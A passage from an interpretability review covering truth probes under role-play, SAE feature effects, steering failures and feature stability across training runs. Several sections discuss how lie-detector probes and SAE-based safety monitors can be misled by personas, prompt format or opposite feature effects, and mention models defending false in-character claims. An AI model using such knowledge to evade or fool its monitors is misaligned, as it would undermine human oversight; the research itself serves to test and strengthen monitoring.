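The reading "true for the character" explains this easily, since someone who believes in chakras can also know that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum. It fits the argument between two speakers, and the weak effect of stories, where the model writes as an author instead of playing a believer. It also fits the probe's training on opposite day, because a character playing that game knows the real answer and says something else. "True for the character" and "factual" therefore agree in those examples. Lampinen and colleagues favour a similar account, in which the model's representations adapt to a role but its knowledge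 doesn't fundamentally change.

Such a direction could plausibly arise during training. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer toy model on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The model developed a direction that separated true statements from false ones. If larger models learn truth partly in this way, their truth directions might also depend on what kind of speaker produced the surrounding text.

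But playing a character often changes truth readings only slightly. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin. They compared false statements the character would have believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light, with false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

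Under a persona prompt, falsehoods the character believes scored higher than those it rejects, relative to each group's starting score. This held for all 15 characters, but the believed falsehoods still scored well below true statements. Further training on 300 in-character answers raised the believed falsehoods' scores by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. When a user challenged these falsehoods, the trained models defended them only 14% of the time, and often backed down while staying in character.

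Sturgeon and colleagues mostly placed the statements in the user's turn, where the character wasn't asserting them. They report similar results with the statements in the model's own turn, so the placement probably doesn't explain the small effect.

More intensive training had larger effects. Training a model on a character's values and self-descriptions raised the score by about 0.12, and the resulting models defended the falsehoods 62% of the time. Training on bad medical advice, which made the model more harmful in general, raised the score of statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities by 0.28. It also changed the truth direction, which had a cosine similarity of about 0.58 with the original, compared with 0.97 after the lighter character training. A probe can therefore go out of date when a model's weights change, but weights don't change during a conversation.

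### Separating truth from role and instruction

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested the "true for the character" reading more directly. They had three models answer questions both as an ordinary assistant and as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They then placed the assistant's correct answer and the character's false one after the same character prompt. A probe for what the character holds true should rank these pairs backwards, with an AUROC near 0.

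They also built tests that separate truth from properties that usually accompany it. In one, the prompt describes someone who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but may or may not say so. In another, the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, but only the wrong answer has them. The table gives the AUROC for ranking correct answers above wrong ones in Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe's training data | Same character prompt | Private false belief | Instruction broken by the correct answer |
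|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts, plain text | 0.607 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Simple facts, chat format | 0.885 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Simple facts plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first two probes were trained on affirmative and negated statements about cities and Spanish words. They came much closer to tracking obedience to instructions than to tracking the character's beliefs, since a probe for those beliefs would have scored near 0 in the first two columns. But obedience can't fully explain the results, because a correct answer also goes against the flat-earther prompt, and the chat-format probe still ranked most of those pairs correctly.

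A probe's direction may also combine several properties that occur together in its training data. Its readings look consistent until a new context separates those properties. Whether the probe is right then depends on which property influences its reading most. Under this explanation, the direction represented a mixture of properties all along, and its meaning did not change with the context.

von Klinski and colleagues trained the third probe on simple facts and on prompts that ordered the model to answer wrongly. These prompts resemble the opposite-day examples that Lampinen and colleagues used for their robust probe. Yet the robust probe reversed during conversations, while this one kept ranking correct answers first under the character prompts. It did so in all three models, including Gemma 3 27B, where its AUROC never fell below 0.9.

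Several differences could explain this. The characters came from a short prompt instead of a long conversation, the probe read the end of a full sentence instead of a "Yes" or "No", and the questions were different. von Klinski and colleagues also kept only questions that the ordinary assistant consistently answered correctly. They caution that other confounding properties probably remain. On Gemma 4, one older probe passed their tests for confounding properties almost perfectly but had an AUROC of only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

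The most direct next experiment would be to run the third probe on the replayed chakras conversation. If it still ranked the factual answers first, the information about truth would still be present, and the robust probe would have picked out the wrong direction. If it also reversed, the long conversation would more likely be the cause.

Researchers could also train a new probe late in the conversation, on general facts and half of the chakras questions, and test it on the other half. Success would again show that the facts were still readable along some direction. Comparing the two probes' directions would show how far the old one was from one that worked in that context.

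To distinguish "true for the character" from "the expected answer", the user could ask the chakras believer to answer the next few questions the way a sceptical physicist would. This would change the expected answers but not the character's beliefs. A direction for the character's beliefs should therefore still favour the claims about chakras, while a direction for the expected answer should switch to favouring the physicist's answers.

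Like any revised label, "true for the character" would need testing on new inputs. Researchers could predict the readings for new characters using only what each character believes. If one sign and one threshold worked for every character, the direction would be uniform under that label, though not under "factual".

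## When the same feature has different effects

A feature can respond to the same thing on every input and still affect the output differently across inputs. For example, one steering direction favoured "Yes" before the chakras conversation and "No" after it. Ablating a feature removes the same direction from the activations each time, but later layers combine what remains with the rest of the prompt. Suppose a later layer multiplies the feature's strength by a number that depends on the prompt. If the number is +1 in one prompt and −1 in another, removing the feature lowers a word's score in the first and raises it in the second.

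### Measuring how well effects agree

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, developed Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA) to measure this variation. It uses the model's logits, the scores a model gives to every token in its vocabulary before converting them into probabilities. For one SAE feature, the procedure is:

1. Collect up to 64 contexts in which the feature is active.
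2. In each context, replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them, run the remaining layers and record the logits.
3. Repeat this with the feature set to zero, and subtract the logits from step 2. The resulting list of changes, one per token, is the effect of removing the feature.
4. Divide each effect by its length, so that only its direction counts.
5. Compute the cosine between every pair of effects and take the average.

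Step 2 uses the reconstruction because a comparison with the original activations would count the SAE's reconstruction errors as part of the feature's effect. For n contexts with normalised effects v₁ to vₙ, the average in step 5 is

C_ray = Σ vᵢ·vₖ / (n(n − 1)), summed over all i ≠ k

Suppose three effects lie in a plane at 0°, 60° and 120°. The neighbouring pairs have cosines of 0.5, and the outer pair has a cosine of −0.5, so C_ray is (0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5)/3 ≈ 0.17. If there are only two effects and they point in exactly opposite directions, C_ray is −1, even though both lie on one axis.

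With more contexts, opposed effects are harder to recognise. If 32 effects point one way and 32 the other, C_ray is about −0.02, close to the value for 64 unrelated effects. Hoang and colleagues therefore run further tests on any feature with a C_ray below 0.80. They check whether its effects lie along one axis with both signs, form a few separate groups, or stay within a small number of dimensions. They call effects that spread over many dimensions "diffuse".

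Some scores leave out the sign by design. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) compares each steering effect with the average effect and reports the mean of the cosines both with and without their signs. If three of four equally large effects point one way and the fourth points the opposite way, the signed score is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5, but the unsigned score is 1. Duan found that some properties of a feature, such as how closely other features' directions crowd its own, help predict whether it will steer stably. But the main test of these predictions used the unsigned score, so a "stable" feature could still push some outputs in the opposite direction from the rest.

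### Features for facts and features for operations

Hoang and colleagues expected a feature's effects to depend on its role. They distinguished value-like features, which are tied to fixed information such as the country a city is in, from pointer-like features, which are tied to an operation, such as copying, whose result depends on the prompt. They studied both kinds in three SAEs (standard, top-k and Matryoshka) trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B.

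The search for value-like features used prompts about cities and targeted features that encode which country the city is in. Copying these features' values from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris should make the model answer that Paris is in Japan, without changing its answers about other facts, such as the language spoken in Paris.

For pointer-like features, Hoang and colleagues used four tasks that the model has to solve using information in the prompt. In the simplest, a sequence of random words appears twice, and the model must repeat the word that followed it the first time. In another, the prompt gives labels to sets of trigger words, and the model must then give the label of a set hidden among other words. A third uses rules about invented categories, such as "Every storpist is a stopin". The last is translation, a mixed case because the model also needs to know the words.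 They kept features that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples and passed a similar test within most groups of prompts.

They then removed each task's features together, using only examples the model had answered correctly. On the trigger-word task, removing nine features from the top-k SAE cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine control features with similar activation frequency and strength left it at 93.6% on average. Removing the selected features reduced accuracy more than removing the controls in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, though sometimes only slightly. For copying with the standard SAE, accuracy was 95.7% after removing the selected features and 98.3% after removing the controls.

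The next table combines the results for all three SAEs. The value-like column includes only features with enough measurable effects to analyse, a little over half of those selected. Some pointer-like features count more than once because they were active in several tasks.

| Pattern of effects | Value-like (10,632) | Pointer-like (239) |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | 25 (0.2%) | 3 (1.3%) |
| One axis, both signs | 14 (0.1%) | 0 |
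| A few separate directions | 12 (0.1%) | 0 |
| Low-dimensional | 2,032 (19.1%) | 3 (1.3%) |
| Diffuse | 2,589 (24.4%) | 74 (31.0%) |
| No pattern established | 5,960 (56.1%) | 159 (66.5%) |

Hardly any features of either kind had effects in only one direction. The two kinds differed most clearly in the share of features with low-dimensional effects. For value-like features, that share was 14% in the standard SAE, 36% in the top-k SAE and 30% in the Matryoshka SAE. Even a feature for a fixed fact can have several effects. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a "France" feature might favour other countries in one sentence and other languages in another.

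The 0.80 threshold is demanding, so these results don't show that nearly all features are useless for steering. With many contexts, a feature with a C_ray of 0.5 has effects whose average cosine with their mean direction is about √0.5, or 0.71. It fails the test, but its effects still point in broadly the same direction most of the time.

C_ray also counts changes to every token in the vocabulary. A feature that reliably makes a refusal more likely would still score low if its effects on thousands of irrelevant words varied. Hoang and colleagues describe their thresholds as reporting rules, not universal constants, and they tested only one layer of one fairly small model.

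### One operation, many output words

A pointer-like feature can do the same job in every prompt while affecting different words. Suppose a copying feature adds 1 to the score of whatever word the model should copy. Removing it lowers the score of "apple" by 1 in one prompt and the score of "car" by 1 in another. These effects are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. If every prompt requires a different word, C_ray is also 0.

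But if researchers record the change in the correct word's score, they get −1 every time, and the feature gets a perfect 1 on the consistency score that Barez and colleagues proposed. So the feature's effects are consistent when researchers describe them by the word's role in the prompt, but not when they describe them by the word itself.

A feature with a low C_ray can therefore still be a real part of the model's computation. The low value is evidence against labels such as "makes the model say 'apple'", but not against "helps the model copy".

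Diffuse effects don't show that a feature has a consistent function either, because unrelated effects would also look diffuse. The ablations are better evidence, but Hoang and colleagues removed features in groups, and some features in a group may contribute nothing. A more direct test would remove each feature separately and record how much the correct word's score changed in every prompt. As with a revised label, researchers would need to choose that measure before seeing the results.

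Removing one feature can also fail to show what it does, because other features may share its function. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied three features in a small Qwen3 model that they had labelled "philosophy-of-mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos". When they suppressed any one of them, the model could still write a recipe or explain how to change a tyre. When they suppressed all three, 7 of 72 answers kept their grammar but had placeholder text instead of content, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they disturbed the activations by a similar amount in random directions.

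### Input features and output features

A feature's label usually describes the text that activates the feature, and may be a poor guide to how the feature affects the model's output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which mainly reflect patterns in the text the model has read, from output features, which have an understandable effect on what the model writes next.

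They first compared each feature's decoder direction with the model's output weights to find the 20 tokens that the direction would most promote. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they gave the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and strongly amplified the feature. The score is high if a token on the list then becomes a likely next token.

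One feature in Gemma 2 2B fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Steering with it had no clear effect at moderate strengths, but at high strength the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its list contained forms of the word "hair", and steering with it at a suitable strength produced fluent text about someone's hair.

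Few of the features that Arad and colleagues sampled scored high on both measures. Input features were most common in the first half of the model's layers, and output features in the last third. This pattern makes sense if early layers mainly process the input text and later layers prepare the next word.

Choosing output features improves steering, but by less than the two- to threefold gain that Arad and colleagues report. That gain is relative to published benchmark scores, on a scale from 0 to 2, and their own unfiltered features already scored higher than the published ones. Compared with their unfiltered features, the strictest filter raised the benchmark score from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07. The output score is computed from one neutral prompt, so it can't show whether a feature has the same effect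 on other prompts.

Other results suggest that a good label is weak evidence of a useful effect. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs and scored them on how well labels predicted their features' activations and how well the features steered. The rank correlation between the two scores was about 0.30. Leaving ties aside, this means the SAE with better labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs. Among features selected for their strong influence on the next token, the correlation was about zero.

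The same problem affects features that correlate with a behaviour. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour aren't necessarily the best for producing it. According to *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), steering works best with activations taken when the model is about to produce the behaviour, rather than from any text where the behaviour appears.

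### When steering backfires

Steering can work on average while pushing many individual answers the wrong way. Tan, Chanin and Lynch (2024) found in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that steering's effect varied widely between inputs and that, for several concepts, reasonable changes to the prompt stopped it from generalising.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how often this happens in a chat version of Llama 2 7B. They used 36 sets of questions. Each set was about one behaviour, and each question had one answer that showed the behaviour and one that didn't. For each set, they used the average difference between the activations for the two answers as the steering direction. They then steered the model on new questions and measured how much the gap between the two answers'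 logits changed.

Steering made the desired answer less likely for about a third of the questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across the sets. An average can hide this. If steering raises the gap by 2 on two thirds of questions and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average change is still +1.

Braun and colleagues found that steering failed more often when the activation differences for individual questions pointed in different directions, or when the activations for the two answers overlapped along the steering direction. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that measures of how well the activations for the two answers separate also predict steerability in several other families of models. Researchers can therefore identify some hard-to-steer behaviours before trying to steer them.

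*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorted steering failures by cause. In the most common group, which made up 30% to 90% of failures, the prompt's activations pointed away from the steering direction. The paper concludes that the model doesn't encode the concept for those prompts. The model may instead encode the concept along a different direction in that context, as models seem to do with truth.

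Stronger steering doesn't solve the problem. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), steering at standard strengths failed on about a quarter of prompts. Much stronger steering almost always changed the answer scores, but it often made the text incoherent or irrelevant.

Increasing a feature's strength can also change the kind of effect it has. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered with the "AI self-disclaimer" feature on questions about the model's identity. Without steering, 87.5% of answers contained a disclaimer about being an AI. At a medium positive strength, the model instead answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. At double that strength, no answers contained a disclaimer.

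A similar feature in Gemma 2 2B made the model speak as "we", this time in coherent text. Such changes may be rare, since a search through 50 Qwen features found no other coherent case. But much of Qwen's text was already incoherent at the strengths where a change might have appeared.

### Where consistent effects are needed

Anyone who steers a model with a feature needs it to push the output in the right direction on the inputs they care about, not just on average. If the feature is meant to increase refusals of harmful requests, the important figure is the share of harmful requests that it makes the model less likely to refuse. Its effects on tokens unrelated to refusal matter less, unless they damage the answer.

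To show that a feature caused one particular refusal, researchers need only show its effect on that input, but a claim that it generally causes refusals requires showing the effect on varied inputs. An explanation of a pointer-like feature has to describe the operation it performs, because no list of words will be right for every prompt.

A monitor that only reads a feature doesn't need that feature to have consistent effects. A barometer helps predict rain even though moving its needle by hand doesn't cause rain. Similarly, an input feature that reliably fires on harmful requests can be used to flag them even if amplifying it does nothing useful.

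*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial example. In two Gemma 3 models, classifiers that used SAE features predicted wrong answers to multiple-choice questions with an average AUROC of about 0.72. The researchers then changed selected features one at a time and measured the gap between the logits of the correct answer and the strongest wrong one. When they edited a feature throughout the question, the average absolute change in the gap was 0.158, but the average signed change was only 0.002, because shifts towards and away from the correct answer almost cancelled out. The direction of the effect also wasn't stable when they changed the prompt's format or the order of the answers.

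The comparison isn't exact, because the classifiers combined up to 1,000 features, and a combination may have more consistent effects than the individual features. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also tested a method from earlier work that predicted errors slightly better, but 95.5% of the features it relied on were strongly associated with properties such as the prompt's format, the answer letters or the topic. A monitor built on such features could fail when the format changes.

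A feature that steers reliably may still be unsuitable for monitoring. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, showed this in a toy model that represented some pairs of concepts in exactly opposite directions. Suppose an SAE feature points along the direction for concept A. On an input with only concept B, the feature's score is negative, so the SAE sets it to zero and a monitor using that feature misses B. But subtracting the feature's direction from the activations adds B. Bal found five pairs in which one concept never activated the matching feature, even though researchers could use that feature to steer towards the concept.

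Evidence about effects can still help a monitor's designers choose between competing labels for a feature, which is one reason Harding's criteria include use. The effects must be consistent if the system also intervenes on the feature, for example by suppressing "harmful request" whenever it fires. If the feature has the opposite of its expected effect on some requests, suppressing it could make a harmful answer more likely even though the monitor detected those requests correctly.

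## Whether the same feature comes back in another training run

Papers on SAEs often use "feature consistency" to mean that a feature reappears when researchers retrain the SAE, not that it behaves consistently across inputs. If a feature doesn't reappear, its label may not describe anything in the new SAE.

### Matching the features of two SAEs

An SAE's features have no natural order, so feature 12 in one run may correspond to feature 9,000 in another. Researchers usually match them by the cosine between their directions. Suppose two runs, A and B, each learn three features, with these cosines:

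| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

One-to-one matching pairs each feature in A with a different feature in B so that the total cosine is as high as possible. Here the best pairs are A1–B1, A2–B2 and A3–B3, with a total of 1.85. A2 is closer to B1 than to B2, but pairing it with B1 would leave A1 without a good match.

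Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, proposed summarising such a matching by the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. It is the average cosine of the matched pairs, ignoring signs:

PW-MCC = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ·bᵢ| / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖bᵢ‖)

Here n is the number of features, aᵢ is the direction of a feature in one run, and bᵢ is the direction of its partner. In the example, PW-MCC is 1.85/3, or about 0.62. Other researchers count the features with a close enough match. With a cut-off of 0.7, only A1 passes under one-to-one matching, but A2 also passes if features may share a partner.

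In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimate each feature's reappearance probability by training many SAEs and counting how many of the others contain a feature whose cosine similarity to it is at least 0.7. If A2 had such a match in 57 of 95 other SAEs, its reappearance probability would be about 0.6. The researchers let several features match the same feature in another SAE, but one-to-one matching gave almost the same results.

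Ignoring signs can matter more. For example, run A might learn three directions in a plane, at 0°, 120° and 240°, while run B learns three at 60°, 180° and 300°. Every direction in B is the exact opposite of one in A, so PW-MCC is a perfect 1. But SAE features fire only on positive scores, so opposite features never fire on the same token, leaving aside the constants that shift the scores. With signs included, the closest match for any of these features has a cosine of only 0.5. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) matches features by how strongly they activate together on the same text rather than by direction.

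### Why two papers disagree about top-k SAEs

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that differed only in their random initialization. They matched the encoder directions and the decoder directions separately, and counted a feature as shared only if both matchings chose the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their features, and smaller SAEs trained on Pythia 160M shared 42%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in one SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

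Many of the features without a counterpart had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted well when it fired. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, and the two had an alignment of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

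Song and colleagues replied that high stability is attainable. Their top-k SAEs reached a PW-MCC of 0.82 on Pythia 160M and 0.79 on Gemma 2 2B. They also proved that if a top-k SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly, and its training data include every allowed combination of features, then any other SAE that does the same must have learned the same directions, apart from their order and scale. Real SAEs meet neither condition exactly, so the theorem gives a reason to expect stable features from top-k training but doesn't guarantee them.

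A PW-MCC of 0.80 is compatible with a figure of 30% because PW-MCC averages the cosines of matched pairs, including partial matches that Paulo and Belrose's rule would reject. The average would be 0.80 if every pair had a cosine of 0.80, or if 80% of the pairs were identical and the rest were at right angles. Paulo and Belrose also used larger SAEs than Song and colleagues, and larger SAEs tend to be less stable. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 92% of features had a match in another run when the SAE had 512 features, 87% when it had 4,096, and 55% when it had 32,768, though the largest SAE also allowed more features to be on at once.

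Two studies disagree about which sparse autoencoder (SAE) design is more stable across training runs. Paulo and Belrose found that standard SAEs, which penalize active features, shared more features than top-k SAEs. Song and colleagues found the reverse. Their feature-matching score, PW-MCC, was only 0.47 for standard SAEs on Pythia and 0.57 on Gemma.

Dead features, which never or almost never fire, probably explain part of this. Such a feature gets little or no training, so it won't reliably move towards the same direction in every run, but it still counts in the average. Song and colleagues' standard SAEs had more dead features than their top-k SAEs. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) reports that Paulo and Belrose themselves suggested this explanation.

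The comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues is consistent with this. Their training included an extra term to revive dead features, and on GPT-2 the standard SAEs were much more stable than the top-k SAEs. With about 62 features active per token, 81% of a standard SAE's features reappeared in at least 95% of other runs, compared with 52% for a top-k SAE with 64 active. But the standard SAE reconstructed the activations less accurately, accounting for 83% of their variance instead of 89%.

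Song and colleagues also chose, for each design, the setting with the highest PW-MCC. On Pythia, the best top-k SAE used the smallest k they tried. The best standard SAE used the largest penalty they tried, so a larger penalty might have helped the standard design. Two studies, one by Paulo and Belrose and one by Gerasimov and colleagues, found that a larger k makes top-k SAEs less stable. A PW-MCC of 0.82 is therefore closer to a best case than to what someone should expect from a downloaded top-k SAE.

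The published version of the reply, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), recommends that researchers report stability alongside reconstruction and sparsity, and Barez and colleagues make a similar recommendation. But researchers also need to describe what changed between runs. *Ablating Archetypes* examines a design that appeared unusually stable, and attributes the result partly to starting every run with the same decoder directions, since the stability measure compares those directions. The encoder's starting weights and the order of the training data did change. Paulo and Belrose, by contrast, varied the starting weights and kept the data order fixed.

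### Which features come back

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 top-k SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature had about a 0.75 probability of reappearing in another run. Roughly half the features, which they called stable, came back in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10%, which they called unstable, came back in at most 5%.

Labels for unstable features tended to describe the surface of the text, such as punctuation, capital letters or fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% of the labels for stable features. Labels for stable features more often described phrases, grammatical roles or broader groups of meanings. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their labels alone with 88% accuracy.

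Unstable features also mattered less to the model's predictions. They fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable features, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them to make the comparison fairer. Removing them still damaged the reconstruction and the prediction of the next token much less than removing stable features did. However, both measurements are averages over ordinary text, so removing a feature that fired only on rare harmful requests would hardly change them, even if the feature mattered a great deal on those requests.

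As a group, the unstable features occupied a similar part of the activation space in every run, so they were not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise unstable features in one SAE from their directions, and it worked almost as well on another SAE. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable features also approximated those of another run well. This shared region is not small, since its effective number of dimensions was about 60% to 65% of the full space, compared with about 80% for stable features.

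A toy model shows how different training runs can find the same region without finding the same features in it. The model had 100 true features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of them crowded into a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. The features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because different SAEs divided the plane differently. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

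Longer training makes more features recur across runs, but only up to a point. In the GPT-2 SAEs, the unstable share fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that met Paulo and Belrose's strict rule rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference SAE's with the smaller amounts of data, and automatic label scores didn't improve consistently with more.

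The SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues compared seem to have had the same random start, since two of the three example pairs have identical feature numbers in both SAEs. The reported percentages therefore measure the effect of more data and may be higher than they would be with different random starts. A match also doesn't guarantee that two features mean the same thing. In one pair with a moderate cosine similarity, the encoder and decoder matchings agreed, but one feature's label was about medicine and the other's was about mathematical expressions and code.

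Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for ways to predict a feature's stability without training a second SAE. The best predictor was crowding, a feature's average cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. In Pythia 70M, crowding alone distinguished stable from unstable features with an AUROC of 0.82, and combining it with five other simple statistics raised this to 0.87. Firing frequency had an AUROC of only 0.61. Song and colleagues had found that frequent features match better across runs, but the large differences were at the extremes of frequency, and most features lie in between.

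Lim and colleagues found that features in crowded regions were more stable than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to leave more ways to place its features. A crowded feature might have appeared stable only because some other direction lay nearby in the next SAE, so they compared when the matched features fired. The activations of a stable feature and its match had a median correlation of 0.90, while those of the feature and its second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03. This is good evidence that the match was the same feature.

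A classifier trained on Pythia 70M also worked on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 it did worse than chance until Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics for that model, which raised its AUROC to 0.77. They note that all their runs used the same data order, which probably made the features easier to match.

Two features that fire on the same tokens may still have different effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also testing whether removing a feature has the same effect as removing its match from another training run. In the image model DINOv2, the share of matched pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11. Whether a feature that passes also keeps its label is still an open question.

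A higher percentage of shared features can also come from having fewer features. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a small penalty on the size of the SAE's weights. The share of live features found in all three runs rose from under 2% to about 35%. But in one of the SAEs they compared, the number of live features fell from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of shared features grew much less than the percentage did.

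Steering with these features succeeded in 13% of trials, up from 6%, although the average label score stayed about the same. The comparison excludes 115 of the 300 features sampled from the new SAE because they had no valid label. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an SAE with fewer features from the start would have done about as well.

A single percentage is also hard to interpret on its own. Jedryszek and Crook's starting figure was under 2%, while Lim and colleagues found that 64% of features were stable at a similar point in the same small model. Jedryszek and Crook's stricter rule explains only part of the difference, since fewer than 10% of their features passed even when they compared decoder directions alone. The rest presumably comes from how each group trained its SAEs.

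### Stable across runs, unreliable across inputs

A feature can reappear in every training run and still miss many instances of its concept. Feature absorption is one reason, since the training objective encourages it in every run. If each SAE learns a "math" feature that doesn't activate on algebra, the feature's direction may match perfectly across runs, but its sensitivity will be equally poor in all of them.

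Retraining can't correct a bad label either. Song and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of matched features' labels from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above about 0.58 averaged 8.3, while those with the lowest cosines averaged less than 2. So features with similar directions get similar labels. But if both features fire most strongly on the same texts, the labelling model gets the same examples both times and can repeat its mistake. The feature labelled "belt" would probably have received the same label in the second run.

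Two runs can also agree because both lack the same features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. A top-k SAE recovered 43% of the features. The other three designs recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common, while accounting for about 71% of the variance. Agreement between two SAEs of these three designs would not be evidence about the rare features that neither had learned.

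A feature that doesn't come back in another run may still be a good one. In the earlier example, two runs each placed three features in a plane, and both sets divided the plane equally well. If the plane represented something continuous, such as the time of day, one SAE might have a feature centred on noon while another had features centred on mid-morning and mid-afternoon, and neither would be wrong. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that many concepts have this kind of continuous structure. An SAE can represent such a concept with a compact group of features that together span it, or with features that each cover one part of it.

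Song and colleagues found a related effect even where the true features were separate. When they gave an SAE twice as many features as there were true ones, the best matches between its features and the true ones had an average cosine of 0.95, but PW-MCC between runs was only 0.77. Because each SAE had more features than it needed, it had several good candidates for one true feature, and different runs ended up with different ones.

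A feature that doesn't come back in another training run needs the same test on inputs as any other. If it fires on nearly all harmful requests and on little else, people can use it for as long as they keep that SAE. Its instability matters if they replace the SAE, because the label may not carry over, or if they want to claim that the model itself divides requests this way.

### Random networks and frozen parts

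A good label doesn't show that a feature reflects something the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They labelled the features automatically and scored the labels in the usual way. In many settings, especially with the larger models, these labels scored about as well as labels for the trained models.

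A random network still turns each token into its own fixed set of numbers, so an SAE can find features that fire on one particular word. When Heap and colleagues gave the model new random numbers every time a token appeared, the label scores fell to about chance. The scores also didn't capture a difference between trained and random models. In trained models, features at later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random models remained tied to one or a few. A feature that fires on every "the" and on nothing else can have perfect specificity and sensitivity without showing that the network has learned anything.

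Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE and left the language model intact. In one version, they fixed every decoder direction at its random starting value, and in another they did the same with the encoder's weights. In a third, they trained the decoder directions but kept each one's cosine similarity with its starting value at 0.8 or above. They compared these with fully trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B.

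The third version's labels had an average accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE, and it did at least as well as that SAE on a test of editing facts about cities. But the third version was far from random, since even a direction at the limit of 0.8 has more than a third of its squared length outside its starting direction, so training can still change it a good deal.

The fully frozen versions give a cleaner test, and their results were mixed. With the encoder fixed, only about 30% of the features had a label accuracy above 0.7. With the decoder directions fixed, the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 after full training. But fixed decoder directions matched full training, at 0.70, on a test that picks the single best feature for detecting a concept such as sentiment. Guessing would score 0.50 on this test. The test chooses from more than 70,000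 features, and almost any concept will correlate with some of them.

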